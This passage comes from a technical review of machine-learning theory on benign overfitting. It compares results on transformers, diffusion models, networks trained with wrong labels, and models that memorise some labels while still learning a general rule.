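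The two parts reinforce each other. When the signal token gets more attention, the network learns to use the signal faster, which in turn makes attention to that token grow faster. The same feedback can also occur for noise tokens. With clean labels, the test loss approaches zero if n·SNR² is at least of constant order and stays above a positive constant if n·SNR² is at most of constant order. As in the noise theorem of Cao, Chen and colleagues, a high test loss does not by itself imply a high test error.

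The transformer studied by Jiang and colleagues needs fewer examples than the convolutional networks of Cao, Chen and colleagues because those networks use a steep activation. They need n·SNR^q to be large for some q above 2, while the transformer needs n·SNR^2 to be large. At an SNR of 0.1 and q = 3, the convolutional network needs about 1,000 examples and the transformer about 100. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage for transformers, but a convolutional network with q = 2 has the same boundary as the transformer, and one with a plain ReLU can succeed at a lower SNR when d is much larger than n.

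The transformer theorem also requires a very large dimension d. For a target training loss ε, d must be at least of order n⁴/ε⁴, multiplied by the larger of SNR⁴ and 1/SNR⁴. At the boundary, where SNR² = 1/n, this becomes n⁶/ε⁴. For n = 100, n⁶ alone is a trillion.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing random disturbances added during training. Han, Huang and colleagues compared such a model with a classifier on the same patch data in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (2024). Both networks use squared activations. The classifier's output weights are fixed, while the diffusion model uses each neuron's weights for both input and output, so training changes both of its layers.

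In the diffusion model, the weights' inner products with the signal and the noise at first grow at a steady rate. Training can reach a point where the gradient is zero and the ratio of the signal inner product to the noise inner product is of order n·SNR². In the classifier, both inner products grow exponentially, which magnifies any difference in rate. If the signal's rate is twice the noise's, the signal inner product has grown 100-fold by the time the noise inner product has grown tenfold. The classifier therefore learns almost only the signal when n·SNR² is above some constant, and almost only the noise when it is below a smaller one.

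Han and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn a more balanced representation of the data than classifiers do. A diffusion model has to reproduce whole images, so learning the noise patch is part of its task, whereas a classifier gains nothing from it on new data. But the contrast depends on the classifier's activation. In the plain ReLU classifier of Kou and colleagues, signal and noise grow in the ratio n·SNR², as they do in the diffusion model. The theorems also require d to be at least of order n⁷m⁵.

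### Wrong labels in deeper networks

Kubo and colleagues tested networks closer to those used in practice. They changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, in batches of 512. All three learned the correct labels within 100 to 300 epochs and began to fit the wrong ones later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proved the same order for two-layer networks.

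By the end, all three networks fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but their results on new images differed. The smallest network's test loss rose and did not recover, and the middle one's levelled off. The largest network's test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 and then fell, even though the network had by then fitted most of the wrong labels and continued to fit them. As the theorems suggest, fitting the training set did not determine how well a network generalised.

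Kubo and colleagues call the largest network's final state benign overfitting, but a falling test loss is not enough evidence for that. They suggest that a small part of the network learns the general pattern while the rest fits the wrong labels in deeper layers. In those layers, they measured a separation between images of the same class with different recorded labels. This separation is partly unavoidable, because the network must eventually give those images different outputs. The middle network separated them about as well as the largest and still did not recover. Depth and width also changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

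### A learned rule hidden by memorised labels

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used a task with a known rule. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 pairs, with up to 80% of the training labels changed.

With so many wrong labels, ReLU networks predicted new sums poorly, but the correct rule was present in their weights. On this task, the weights of trained neurons rise and fall periodically across the 113 numbers. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. The filtered network reached nearly perfect test accuracy even after training with 80% wrong labels, while the discarded part kept most of the ability to fit those labels.

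Much the same filter would work in the signal-plus-noise model. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖ = 2, stored noise outweighs the signal on many new examples. Keeping only the part of each neuron's weights along μ would remove that noise, and on patch data the network would then make no errors. In both cases, filtering requires already knowing what the rule or signal looks like. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the two functions without using the periodic structure, by selecting whole neurons, but this helped much less. That result also fits the model, since every neuron in it has both a signal coefficient and noise coefficients.

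In the signal-plus-noise theorems, the signal helps to fit correct labels and hinders flipped ones from the beginning, but some experiments show a different order of learning. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first epochs, with several optimisers, and saw the same on MNIST with a three-layer network. They attribute this to full-batch training, in which each wrongly labelled example can have a larger effect than a correctly labelled one. Batch size might be part of the explanation, since Kubo and colleagues used small batches and found the opposite order. It can't be the only reason, because the theorems also assume full batches. The task, the number of classes or the optimiser must also play a part, and the existing experiments do not separate them.

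### Other theories of memorising and generalising

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) treats memorisation as part of the goal. Its data resemble those in the kernel study of early stopping, with labels that follow a linear rule except for a fraction ε decided by coin flips. Each coin flip stands for an isolated fact, such as the name of a capital city. To the learner, this is the same as flipping labels with probability p = ε/2. But here a good learner must both apply the rule to new inputs and return the recorded labels of the facts.

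In the theorems on benign overfitting, recalling the facts and predicting new labels are compatible because d is much larger than n. Farné and colleagues let n and d grow in a fixed ratio n/d, which can exceed 1, so improving one can worsen the other. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per dimension, a linear classifier can't do both well, however strongly training penalises large weights. A kernel method based on ReLU features recalls nearly all the facts and still predicts new labels well. With the hinge loss, its lowest error on new inputs is 20.3%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method, but the penalty strength that gives this error may not be the one at which the method recalls the most facts.

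The balance between a nonlinear kernel's linear part and the remainder determines how well it works, as in the early-stopping study. In the ReLU kernel, the linear part is about 2.8 times as large as the remainder. In a kernel based on the smooth, S-shaped error function, it is about 10.6 times as large, and that kernel does not achieve both aims together. These results partly answer the linear-classifier objection, since a nonlinear method succeeds where a linear one fails. They also show that nonlinear features can make up for a shortage of input dimensions. However, the features are fixed in advance, so the theory does not describe how training would create them. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10, features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced the conflict between recall and generalisation, whereas the conflict remained with fixed kernels.

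Litman and Guo's theory aims to cover any architecture. It divides the possible changes in a network's training outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it did not. They prove that errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, and they attribute benign overfitting to label errors ending up there. But if training did not reduce the loss in some direction, the network has not fitted the errors in that direction. With squared loss, a network that has fitted every label, whatever the labels were, has nothing left in the reservoir, so the reservoir can't account for wrong labels that the network has fitted. For overfitting to be benign, those fitted labels must have little effect on new predictions. The signal-plus-noise model provides a way to calculate that effect, but only under its much narrower assumptions about the data.
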